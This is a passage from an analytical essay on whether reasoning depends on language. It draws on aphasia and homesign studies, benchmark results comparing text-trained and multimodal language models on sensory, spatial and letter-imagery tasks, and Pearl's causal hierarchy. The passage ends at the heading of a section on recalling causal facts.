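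### When language and reasoning fail together

Larger studies of stroke patients have found that people with aphasia often reason worse. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, compared 37 people with aphasia to 23 people who had also had left-hemisphere strokes but whose language was normal. On Picture Arrangement, the test on which S.A. had done so well, the aphasia group averaged 35% and the other group 61%.

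They also gave a card-sorting test to 81 patients, some of them probably the same people. Patients had to discover from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changed without warning. People with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six sorts, and people without it completed 4.4. Those who understood less speech completed fewer sorts (a correlation of 0.46). The seven people whose types of aphasia most affect comprehension completed at most one sort each.

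Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas that support other kinds of thinking, so a stroke can easily damage both. A person who has lost one ability but kept the other is therefore more informative than a group in which both have declined.

This reply is a convincing explanation of the correlations. The aphasia group in the Picture Arrangement study had lost more than four times as much brain tissue as the comparison group. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damage, but strokes that cause the same amount of damage can affect different areas, and they acknowledge that separate but overlapping networks could explain their results.

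They argue that the problem is specific to reasoning, because the groups did not differ reliably on Picture Completion, in which people find what is missing from a drawing. But the aphasia group scored lower on that test too, at 49% against 69%. By published norms, slightly more people in the aphasia group were impaired on Picture Completion (19%) than on Picture Arrangement (14%). This looks more like broad damage than the loss of a tool for reasoning.

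However, Baldo and colleagues also argue that studies like Varley's tested the wrong patients, and this reply does not answer that. S.A., S.O. and P.R. had lost most of their grammar but could still match about nine in ten spoken words to the right picture. Many of Baldo's own patients with poor grammar also reasoned well. The patients who reasoned worst had trouble understanding even single words and could not produce meaningful speech. Baldo and colleagues suspect that they had lost meaningful inner speech as well. PH, who understood false beliefs well, did very badly at card sorting, so passing one kind of test doesn't guarantee passing the other.

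The patients who reason well therefore show that people can reason without grammar, but not that they can reason without words. Kean's scans are some evidence that they can, because the language network, which processes word meanings as well as grammar, was barely involved in finding list rules. A person who reasons well despite very poor comprehension of words would be more direct evidence. Baldo and colleagues looked for such a person in their card-sorting data and found nobody. On Picture Arrangement, though, one person with Wernicke's aphasia, which severely affects comprehension, scored 70%, above the average for patients without aphasia.

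### Reasoning while talking

Verbal-interference experiments also test whether reasoning depends on language. Healthy people repeat a syllable or some speech while they do another task, which makes it harder to use words for that task. If their performance drops, they may have been using words to do it.

In 1999 Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues used this method to study how people find their bearings. They disoriented adults in a rectangular room with one coloured wall, then had them find a hidden object by combining the wall's colour with the room's shape. The adults had difficulty doing this while repeating speech, but not while clapping along to a rhythm. The researchers concluded that language lets people combine the two kinds of information. But another team gave a similar task to five people with aphasia and found that language was not essential to it, though they thought it probably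 helped.

In experiments on reasoning about false beliefs, the apparent role of language depends heavily on the comparison task. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought* describes a study in which a verbal task disrupted this reasoning and a nonverbal one did not. When other researchers matched the two tasks better for difficulty, both were equally disruptive. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* points out that talking on a mobile phone can impair driving as badly as being drunk, which does not show that people use language to steer.

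Kean and colleagues want researchers to compare a verbal interference task to a nonverbal one that is equally difficult on its own, and to show that the verbal task disrupts reasoning more. Many studies do not meet this standard. Kean and colleagues also object that repeating a syllable mainly occupies brain areas that control and perceive speech, rather than the language network.

The demand for matched controls is reasonable, as the false-belief experiments show. The objection about speech areas is weaker against Baldo, who thinks that inner speech helps people keep information in mind and monitor what they are doing. Repeating a syllable could disrupt inner speech without affecting grammar. Baldo's view would fit Nedergaard and Lupyan's finding that people with less inner speech remember fewer words.

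The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Baldo and colleagues claim only that language supports reasoning, not that reasoning is impossible without it. Kean and colleagues accept that putting intermediate results into words can help, just as writing down numerals or drawing a diagram can. S.A.'s scores are compatible with both positions.

### Growing up without a language

S.A. may have come to understand exact numbers by learning to count aloud as a child, and kept that understanding when number words became difficult for him. Researchers have to study people who never had number words to find out whether people can reach that understanding another way.

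Some deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language. These children can't hear speech and see no signing, so they invent gestures, called *homesign*, to communicate with their families. Some reach adulthood without learning any other language.

In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua. The homesigners had jobs, used money and lived among people who counted. When they described sets of objects, they held up fingers to show how many there were. They were accurate up to three, but for larger sets the number of fingers was often only roughly right. They made similar mistakes when the researchers asked them to lay out as many objects as were in front of them, which requires no communication about number.

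Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did much better, so a lack of schooling does not explain the result. The homesigners also lived in a society that uses numbers, but this was not enough. They seem to have lacked a counting routine, which most children learn along with number words. S.O., by contrast, had trouble writing number words but could still calculate with numerals, presumably because he had learned to count long before. Language may therefore be important for learning exact number but unnecessary for using it afterwards. However, someone might be able to learn to count with tally marks or beads, without any words.

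Dedre Gentner and colleagues reported similar results about space in 2013. Young deaf homesigners in Istanbul did not use gestures for spatial relations such as one thing being on top of another. The researchers then gave another group of homesigners a task with two boxes, each with a top, middle and bottom level. Each child saw where a card was in one box and had to find the card in the matching place in the other. The homesigners did worse than hearing Turkish children who had done equally well on a different cognitive task.

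The deaf homesigners could see the boxes, but words such as "top" and "middle" may have helped the hearing children notice that places in two boxes can correspond. Fedorenko and colleagues describe related evidence that teaching children or other primates a word or symbol for "same" can help them solve problems about relations. But Gentner's study is correlational, and the homesigners had also missed years of conversation in which adults draw children's attention to such relations.

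In 2017 Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola tested whether a lifetime of watching other people is enough to learn that they can have false beliefs. They compared adult homesigners in Nicaragua with hearing people who had little schooling and with deaf people who used Nicaraguan Sign Language, which emerged when deaf children began to meet at school in the late 1970s. The homesigners did as well as the others at working out what someone else could see, and at understanding that a photograph still shows an object in its old place after someone moves the object. But they did worse on tests of false belief, even though the researchers had designed the tests to require minimal language.

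The photograph task also requires people to separate an outdated representation from the way things are now, so the homesigners could do that general kind of reasoning. They had trouble when the outdated representation was in someone's mind, where they could not see it. People may learn that others hold false beliefs mainly through conversation. But knowing a language does not guarantee success, since the comparison groups sometimes failed the false-belief tests too.

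Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas had already found evidence suggesting that people can catch up as adults. In a 2009 study, they tested some of the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, who had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing and did poorly on false-belief tasks. Two years later, the signers used more of these signs and understood false beliefs better.

Baldo and colleagues describe a broader difficulty in Chelsea, a woman who was born deaf and had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. Her scores were average or better on jigsaw-like puzzles and on copying patterns with blocks, but consistently in the impaired range on Picture Arrangement. On a matrices test, she solved all the items that required completing a visual pattern but only 20% of those that required reasoning about relations.

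S.A., who lost his grammar after decades of using it, could still put pictures in order and solve matrices, while Chelsea, who never learned grammar, did poorly at both. This is what we would expect if language helps people learn to reason about relations and becomes less important later. But Chelsea also had no formal education until she was 32, which may explain her results instead. Her parents scored in the normal range with little schooling, but even six or nine years is much more than none.

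Fedorenko and colleagues instead attribute such difficulties to deprived children missing the information that language carries. They point out that people deprived of language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build causal chains, although some abilities develop late. If they are right, language gives children things to think about rather than the medium in which they think. Their account explains Chelsea's trouble with picture stories better than her trouble with matrices, which depend very little on knowledge of the world.

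The homesign studies support the claim that people rarely develop certain abilities, including understanding exact numbers and false beliefs, without a shared language. They do not support the strongest form of the necessity claim, that nobody can learn to reason at all without language. Homesigners also have some language, since they communicate with gestures they have invented. Someone without even these might have greater difficulties.

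### Two men and many years of speech

Kean and colleagues tested only two patients because hardly anyone loses as much grammar as S.A. and G.S. and remains well enough to take part. People with milder aphasia would have been less informative, since they might reason with whatever language they had left. Two cases can disprove the claim that nobody reasons without grammar, but they can't show how often reasoning survives such damage. S.A. also took part in the 2000 and 2005 studies, so the three results are less independent than they appear.

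Both men were in their forties when they lost their language, and Kean and colleagues say their research does not address whether language helps children learn to reason. Brain scans of young children do not settle this either. Fedorenko and colleagues cite evidence that the language network is already separate from the areas used for other demanding tasks by age four, but most four-year-olds have been hearing people talk since birth.

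## How well do text-trained models handle appearance and space?

S.A. and G.S., like everyone else described so far, had learned from at least some of their senses, so their cases cannot show what a learner could get from words alone. A text-trained model can show this, because if it knows that orange is closer to red than to blue, or can work out what a letter looks like upside down, it must have learned this from text.

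Researchers have tested what models know about how things look, sound and feel, and how well they reason about shapes and layouts. But many of the best scores come from multimodal models, so those scores are weak evidence that language alone suffices for intelligence.

### Comparing colours, sounds and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli, then compared the answers with people's ratings from perception experiments. The models received only descriptions, such as the frequency of a tone or a code for the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Four of the six "modalities" involve hearing (pitch, loudness, spoken consonants and timbre), and the other two are colour and taste. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes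 a violin from a flute.

The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour. The correlations were weaker for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42). But even two halves of the group of human raters correlated with each other at only 0.63 for consonants.

The ratings also reproduced some well-known patterns. Western listeners find two notes unusually similar when they are an octave apart, meaning one has twice the frequency of the other. The models' ratings also rose at that interval. GPT-4's colour ratings formed the same wheel as sighted people's ratings.

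A model might get some of these answers by arithmetic, since 880 is twice 440 and a colour code is a set of numbers. Marjieh and colleagues therefore replaced each code with the nearest colour name, and the correlation between GPT-4's answers and people's fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. When they instead used words that people associate with the colours, the correlation was still 0.53. They also shifted each tone by a tenth of a semitone, so that the frequencies no longer matched standard musical notes, and the correlations stayed high, at 0.86 for GPT-3. This rules out looking the notes up in a remembered table, but a model could still use the fact that one number is about twice another.

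GPT-4 had seen images in training, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had seen only text. If images had taught GPT-4 how colours compare, its advantage over the other two should have been largest for colour. Its correlation was 0.15 higher than their average for colour, but 0.16 higher for pitch and taste, which pictures don't convey. GPT-4 also did slightly worse when it saw the actual colours (0.77) than when it read their names. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored above 0.6 on colour, so text contains a good deal of information about how colours relate, as the knowledge of people born blind would suggest.

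In a second experiment, people and models chose names for 330 colours. Russian has separate common words for light and dark blue, and GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction when it answered in Russian. But the models were less accurate at naming colours than at comparing them. GPT-4 chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 colours, while English speakers chose it for 15.

### Words for senses and actions

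Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested models on about 4,400 words instead of pairs of stimuli, using eighteen scales on which thousands of people had already rated the words. Seven scales cover general features, such as how exciting or large the thing is. Six measure how much people experience it through each sense, including sensations inside the body. Five measure how much they experience it by moving the hands, legs, mouth, head or torso.

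People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between one person and another as a benchmark. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Images in training? | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
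| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-trained models did not reach the human benchmark on any scale for senses or actions. Actions were especially hard. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely write about which parts of the body they use, or that knowledge of actions may depend more on having a body.

They also looked for an effect of image training. Some scales are closely related to vision in people's ratings. For example, words that score high on vision also tend to be easy to imagine. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on these scales, and the link with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%.

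This is weak evidence that images caused the improvement, because OpenAI and Google changed much else between models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is hard to isolate. In their person-by-person comparison, GPT-4's largest gain over GPT-3.5 was on taste, which is hard to attribute to images because taste is almost unrelated to vision in people's ratings (a correlation of 0.01). Gemini was also trained on images but fell short of the human benchmark on all the sensory scales.

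Marjieh's results look better for text than Xu's, partly because the two studies measured different things. A model can correctly rate lemons as tasting more like limes than like bread without accurately rating how strongly people associate the word "lemon" with their hands. Text contains a lot of information about how tastes compare, but it may contain little about what a typical reader feels or does. Both studies tested knowledge, so a model could do well on either without being able to reason about space.

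### Building an umbrella out of letters

If you turn a capital D 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom, in the centre, the result looks like an umbrella. The curved side of the D, which used to face right, now faces up and forms a dome over the flat base made by the straight side. The J hangs below it like a handle with a hook.

Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published this puzzle in 1989. None of its steps mentions an umbrella, and nobody can guess the object before the last step. Many psychologists concluded that people solve such puzzles by looking at a mental picture, so the puzzles became part of the debate about whether mental images are pictorial.

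In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 60 puzzles of this kind to people and models. They adapted 12 from the 1989 study and invented the other 48 so that models could not have read the answers. Each puzzle had two to four steps. In one new puzzle, two lowercase o's touch side by side, a third sits on top of them, and a v is attached underneath. Good answers include ice cream, balloons and a bouquet.

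The 100 human participants each heard 15 randomly chosen puzzles and could replay the recordings, but could not draw. The recordings used phrases like "B, as in Bravo" to avoid confusion between letters. The models read the instructions as text.

Several answers could be reasonable, so another 376 people looked at a drawing of each final shape and rated how well the answers described it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to answers that only repeated the instructions, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, so McCarty and Morales also graded all the answers and averaged their own grades with the raters'.

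| | Mean score (1 to 5) | Images in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | Yes |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | Yes |
| People | 2.85 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 | Yes |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 | Yes |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 | No |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro reliably outscored people. OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.13, also higher than people, but its lead did not meet the stricter threshold McCarty and Morales set to account for their many comparisons.

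The models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. Forty-eight of the puzzles were new, and McCarty and Morales point out that no model solved all twelve of the old ones. GPT-4.1 and o3 also have the same cutoff date, so they may have shared training data, yet their scores differ by a full point.

Drawing did not help the models. When o3 used an image generator to draw the shape and modify it at each step, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better with images than without them. Image generators often make mistakes when combining parts, so these models may have been reasoning from bad drawings.

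Vivid mental images did not seem to help people either. Scores on the VVIQ imagery questionnaire were not reliably related to success, and the slight trend was negative (a correlation of −0.17). The one participant with the minimum VVIQ score of 16 came fifth out of 100. Of the seven people who reported the most vivid imagery, four finished in the bottom quarter. One person's rank is weak evidence, especially since some participants got easier puzzles than others, but it fits the finding that people with aphantasia can rotate shapes accurately.

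McCarty and Morales argue that language alone may be enough to solve these puzzles. Their results support the idea that reasoning in text is enough, because the best models apparently worked through the puzzles in text without generating any pictures. But the results don't support the idea that training on text alone is enough, because Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and the o3 models were also trained on images, and some of their information about umbrellas may have come from pictures.

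Models that had seen no images did badly. Alibaba's Qwen 3, which was trained on text, had the lowest score of all. DeepSeek-R1, also trained on text, scored below people, as did every other model with publicly available weights. But these models differ from the top-scoring models in many ways besides image training. Qwen 3 VL, which can process images, also scored far below people, and its lead over Qwen 3 was not statistically reliable. We can't tell from this experiment whether Qwen 3 scored low because it had never seen an image or because it was a weaker model overall.

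### The same model with and without images

A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images. Some pairs come close, because developers often make a multimodal model by attaching an image-processing component to a finished language model and training the two together. Alibaba has released both the text-only and multimodal versions of several Qwen models.

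*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such pairs on 3,892 questions about space. Each question describes a scene entirely in words, often with distances and angles. Some ask where a street would appear after a turn, or whether a robot's grip would succeed. Others ask how many objects are in a room, given descriptions of several overlapping views. To answer those, a model has to work out whether, for example, a mixer in the middle of the north view is the same one as at the left of the east view.

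The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each pair. People got 74.4% right, and guessing would give 27.3%. Only the Qwen3 models have a mode in which they write out a chain of thought before answering.

| Pair | Text-trained | Multimodal | Text-trained, with chain of thought | Multimodal, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 34.81 | 35.54 | – | – |
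| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 42.57 | 45.45 | – | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 34.68 | 38.67 | 42.26 | 43.70 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 37.91 | 42.10 | 45.04 | 45.66 |

The multimodal version did better in all four pairs, even though none of the questions included an image. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model learns about spatial relations from millions of images and can apply this knowledge to written descriptions.

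However, the multimodal models' advantage almost disappeared when both kinds of model wrote out their reasoning. For the pair with 8 billion parameters, it shrank from 4.2 percentage points to 0.6. The clearest case is a task of spotting contradictions about which objects are present in different views. Without a chain of thought, the text-trained model got 26.5% right and the multimodal one 45%; with one, they got 48% and 51.5%. A model can't learn new facts by writing longer answers, so the text-trained model must already have had most of the knowledge the task required. Image training may have made that knowledge easier to use in a quick answer.

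Even the original gap might not be due to images. The multimodal versions went through additional training, which could have helped in other ways. A vision model from the Qwen family also generated some of the scene descriptions and questions, and the familiar wording may have helped related models.

The result for the largest pair has another problem. Qwen2.5-72B scores below chance on two tasks, and its scores on both exactly match those of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from another company. This could be a copying error, or both models may have kept choosing the same option. Without the category of questions that includes these tasks, the multimodal version still leads by about 2.5 points, so the problem does not explain the gap.

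Neither training method produced good mental rotation. With a chain of thought, the text-trained model with 8 billion parameters got 27% of the rotation questions right and its multimodal counterpart got 28%. Guessing would give 25%, and people got 68%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score of any model, at 59.5%, but got only 45% on rotation. If the text-trained model had failed at rotation because it lacked visual training, we would expect its multimodal counterpart to do noticeably better.

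By contrast, the text-trained model got 78% right on questions about how the observer or an object had moved, compared with 75% for the multimodal model and 83% for people.

Text-trained models can also beat multimodal ones from other companies. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LTD-Bench*, asked models to draw and recognise shapes through text. In the easiest tasks, a shape is a grid of ones and zeros. A capital H in three rows, for instance, is:

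1 0 1
1 1 1
1 0 1

In harder tasks, models wrote programs that draw letters out of curves, or read such a program and named the letter. The hardest task was to draw things like a cat with pointed ears and long whiskers. The text-trained DeepSeek-R1 averaged 71.5%, ahead of the multimodal GPT-4.1-mini (64.4%) and GPT-4o (52.2%). DeepSeek-V3, also text-trained, averaged 58.5%.

The ranking shows that a model that has never seen an image can draw and recognise simple shapes better than some multimodal models. It doesn't show that image training is useless, because the models differ in other ways too. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the scores were poor compared with those of human experts, who could do the easier tasks almost perfectly from the same text.

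The Qwen pairs are the closest thing here to a controlled experiment, and they suggest that image training gives a small advantage on written questions about space. The largest pair did not use chains of thought, so these pairs don't show whether the advantage would also shrink in bigger models.

### When do longer chains of thought help?

OpenAI lets users set how much GPT-5 reasons before it answers. McCarty and Morales tested four settings on the letter puzzles:

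| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 2.04 |
| Low | 2.53 |
| Medium | 2.97 |
| High | 3.35 |

People averaged 2.85, so the same model did much worse or clearly better than people depending on how much it wrote before answering. The high setting was statistically reliably better than low or minimal, but not reliably different from medium.

These puzzles suit a chain of thought because words can describe how each step changes the shape. After the first turn, a model can write that the D is now a dome with a flat bottom, then use that description when it adds the J.

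The benefit of written reasoning depends on the task. In Lin and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of thought, recognised 74% of shapes, while DeepSeek-V3 recognised 50%. The difference was smaller when the models had to draw, at 73% against 65%. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs more than doubled its recognition score, from 15% to 33%, but became slightly worse at drawing. Lin and colleagues suggest that drawing relies more on spatial imagination, which reasoning in words does not improve. A simpler possibility is that a model can identify a letter by checking a grid row by row but has no such procedure for drawing a cat. The models in both comparisons also differed in training, so the length of the written reasoning is not the only possible cause.

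Guo and colleagues found that most models did better with a chain of thought than without one. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 37.1% to 43.7%, but InternVL3.5-4B, a small multimodal model, fell slightly from 40.0% to 39.0%.

More reasoning helped much less when the puzzle was a picture. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models on five kinds of visual puzzle. In one, Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park. On a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 wrote about 13 times as much as on a low one but was no more accurate. People took longer over harder puzzles, while Gemini 3 wrote no more for the hardest level than for the middle one.

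### Coordinates are easier than pictures

Zeller and colleagues also turned Rush Hour into text, listing the size of the car park, the position of the exit, and each vehicle's coordinates, size, angle and direction of travel. The vehicles stood at odd angles, so a solver had to calculate whether they would collide. People would find this far more tedious than looking at the picture.

Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well with the list as people did with the picture. The models did far worse with the picture, and Gemini 3 performed like a person who had only five to ten seconds per puzzle. The models could evidently plan the moves, and their main difficulty was getting the layout from the image.

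The human comparison group was only five doctoral students, two of whom had worked on the study. More importantly for the sufficiency claim, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 are multimodal. Their success shows that a model can solve a spatial problem when both the question and the reasoning are in text, but it does not show whether a model trained only on text could do the same.

Zeller and colleagues also tested whether models reason better if they can generate pictures as they go, as many people believe they do themselves. Versions of Gemini that drew intermediate images did no better overall than versions that only wrote, partly because mistakes in the drawings accumulated from step to step. But even when given correct drawings, the models often failed to use them. Correct drawings helped a lot in a puzzle that involved fitting pieces into an outline. In two folding puzzles, correct drawings only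 brought the models back to the level they had reached without drawing.

In Rush Hour, the researchers extracted one sequence of moves from a model's text and another from its drawings, and the two often did not match. Even on the easiest level, about half of the puzzles that a model solved were solved only in the text or only in the drawings. The models were not reliably using the drawings to guide or record their written reasoning.

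In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) gave a model a tool to use in place of mental imagery. Each problem shows an object made of small cubes and three alternatives, one of which is not a rotation of that object. The model could tell the tool to rotate an object by some angle and get back a picture of the result, so it never had to keep track of a three-dimensional shape itself.

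GPT-5.2 got 50% right without the tool and between 50% and 62.5% with it. Guessing would give 33%, and people in an earlier study got 79%. Hayashi and Hirata found that the model used the tool to inspect objects from different sides, then reasoned in words about the number and arrangement of their cubes. It never turned one object until it matched another.

When the tool could reset objects to a standard view, accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%, because matching objects then looked identical. So GPT-5.2 could compare two pictures of an object in the same position, but had trouble with pictures from different angles. In another test, Hayashi and Hirata showed it an object before and after a 15-degree turn and asked which way the object had moved. It was right about one direction out of six. For a downward turn, it answered "up" because it could see the top.

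Hayashi and Hirata call this "functional aphantasia", although they stress that the term is only a metaphor. The metaphor is misleading, since people with aphantasia rotate block figures about as accurately as everyone else. GPT-5.2 was more like the newly sighted children in India, in that it had trouble recognising shapes by sight, but not necessarily reasoning about them.

The failure doesn't seem to be built into the kind of network that language models use. VGGT, a specialised vision model of the same general type, found the correct rotation for 41 of 80 pairs of pictures, while the language model with the tool aligned only 14. Its developers had trained it to work out camera positions, so Hayashi and Hirata blame the training of general-purpose models. Training methods change quickly, and GPT-5.4 was the newest OpenAI model they tested, so their scores say little about what later models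 can do. (GPT-5.4 actually did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, with between 45% and 52%.)

### A sense of layout without pictures

If pictures help models so little, another representation of space might work better. *The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026) proposes one based partly on the spatial abilities of people with aphantasia and people born blind. It concludes that a language model needs a way to track objects and positions, but doesn't need images.

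They added a workspace to Qwen3-1.7B, a small text-trained model. The workspace stores two things for each object. One is a set of 32 numbers that represents the object's outline. The other is its pose:

pose = (x, y, cos θ, sin θ, size)

Here *x* and *y* give the object's position on a flat surface, and *θ* is its angle of rotation. Using the cosine and sine of *θ* instead of *θ* itself gives similar values to 359 degrees and 1 degree, which are nearly the same orientation.

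When the model reads "move the triangle 0.8 to the right", it calculates a change and adds it to the stored pose, so a triangle at *x* = −0.6 moves to 0.2. If a cup is also there, the model can answer that the triangle is inside the cup. When it answers, it has access only to the question and the workspace, not to any of the earlier text.

The modified model answered 71% of 300 test problems correctly. Accuracy fell to 38% when the researchers replaced the contents of the workspace with zeros, and to 36% when they replaced them with random values. The model was nearly perfect on questions about relative position, but got only 55% right on questions about whether outlines touched or how far apart they were. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary English text.

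Magnan and Kozlowski trained the model to match 2,840 nouns to about fifty basic outlines, then tested it on 32 other nouns, including "croissant" and "umbrella". It chose the right outline for 74% of them. The training taught it which outlines were available, but matching one to a croissant depended on what it had learned about the word from text. It could not produce a shape that was missing from the set, such as a heart.

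The workspace results are weaker evidence that text-trained models need something extra. The researchers hid the text because a capable language model could have added 0.8 to −0.6 in words and ignored the workspace. With the text hidden, the model was bound to fail when they emptied the workspace. Magnan and Kozlowski also don't report how well the original Qwen3-1.7B answers the same spatial questions from the text, with or without a chain of thought. Without that comparison, their experiment shows that a language model can learn to use a nonverbal map, but not that the map improves its reasoning.

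## Can a model learn causal reasoning from text?

The sufficiency claim covers causal as well as spatial reasoning, and the main objection about causes is mathematical. A learner that only observes what happens often cannot tell what causes what, however much it observes. This limit applies to a model that learns from video as much as to one that learns from text.

### Two machines with the same records

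Suppose a factory has two machines, each with a warning lamp that is on half the time. X is 1 when the lamp is on, and Y is 1 when the machine stops within the hour. Over 100 hours, both machines produce the same record:

| | Stops (Y = 1) | Keeps running (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on (X = 1) | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Lamp off (X = 0) | 10 hours | 40 hours |

Each machine stops in 80% of the hours when its lamp is on and 20% of the hours when it is off.

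In one machine, the lamp drains power from the motor, so turning on the lamp makes the motor more likely to stop. In the other, overheating turns on the lamp and makes the motor more likely to stop, but the lamp has no effect on the motor, and nobody records the temperature.

Now an engineer rewires both lamps so that they stay on. This is an intervention, because the engineer sets X from outside instead of waiting to see what it does. The machine whose lamp drains power will stop in 80% of hours. The other machine still overheats half the time, so the chance that it stops is:

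0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The records can't tell the engineer whether to expect 80% or 50%, and another million hours of them would not help.

The same problem arises with real data. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) discusses the finding that countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per person (a correlation of 0.79). Chocolate might help people win prizes, or national wealth might increase both chocolate consumption and prizes. The correlation fits either explanation, so we have to rely on what we already know about chocolate to reject the first.

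### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives examples like these:

| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom reveal about a disease? |
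| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

He writes P(Y | X) for the probability of Y when we see X, and P(Y | do(X)) for its probability when we make X happen. In the overheating machine, the probability of a stop is 80% when we see the lamp on and 50% when we turn it on ourselves.

An experiment can leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose one shows that the lamp in the other machine raises the chance of a stop from 20% to 80%. If the lamp was on this morning and the machine stopped, we still don't know whether it would have stopped with the lamp off.

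If an experiment finds that the machine stops in 80% of hours with the lamp on and 20% with it off, we still can't tell how many of the stops with the lamp on would have happened anyway. The machine might stop in 20% of hours whatever the lamp does, and in another 60% only with the lamp on. Then 20 of every 80 stops with the lamp on, or 25%, would have happened anyway. Or it might stop in 80% of hours only with the lamp on, and in the other 20% only with the lamp off, in which case none of those stops would have happened anyway. Telling these cases apart requires knowing more about how the machine works.

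Pearl argued that we cannot answer questions at one level of his causal hierarchy using only data from lower levels. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions.

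Observations can still rule out some causal explanations. If rain and sprinklers occur independently, but each tends to occur with wet grass, wet grass is unlikely to be causing both, because then they would tend to occur together. Some algorithms for finding causes rely on patterns like this. But in 2018 Pearl concluded that standard machine learning systems were limited to the level of association, whatever their training optimised.

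### What people write about causes

Five years later, Pearl changed his mind about part of this. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that his restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". Written text includes information about interventions and counterfactuals. For example, a repair manual might explain that the lamp only signals overheating, and a technician might report that replacing the bulb made no difference. A model trained on these sentences learns about the effect of an intervention, which no number of lamp records would show.

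*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive learning from learning from observational data. Someone who reads a report of an experiment learns passively, but from experimental results. Text also contains explanations of why an experiment worked and descriptions of how people tracked down a fault.

Even counterfactuals can appear in training data. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) uses systems in which Y = βX + U, where U stands for everything else that affects Y. If β is 3 and we observe X = 2 and Y = 7, U must be 1, so Y would have been 13 if X had been 4. The training sequences include the correct counterfactual answer, so a model trained on them receives information about the third level without ever acting on anything.

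The mathematical objection therefore leaves open whether a text-trained model can learn about causes, but it shows that the information must come from a source such as a reported experiment or a written assumption.

Zečević and colleagues accept that text provides this way around the theorem. A language model can read on Wikipedia that altitude affects temperature, which a physicist can work out by measuring temperatures at many altitudes. But Zečević and colleagues suggest that models answer causal questions by learning which statements about causes go together. They call the models "causal parrots" because they think models only recite what people have written, which would include people's mistakes.

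This label is harsher than their own definitions, under which a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact about interventions, wherever that fact came from. The label is then mainly a prediction that models will fail to generalise to systems nobody has written about. Pearl made a similar prediction in 2023. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly told him that a prisoner facing two riflemen would still have died if one of them had not fired. But he had published that puzzle in a popular book, and he expected ChatGPT to need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

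To test these predictions, we need to distinguish recalling causal facts, reasoning about a causal structure that someone has described, and discovering an unknown structure through experiments.

### Recalling what causes what

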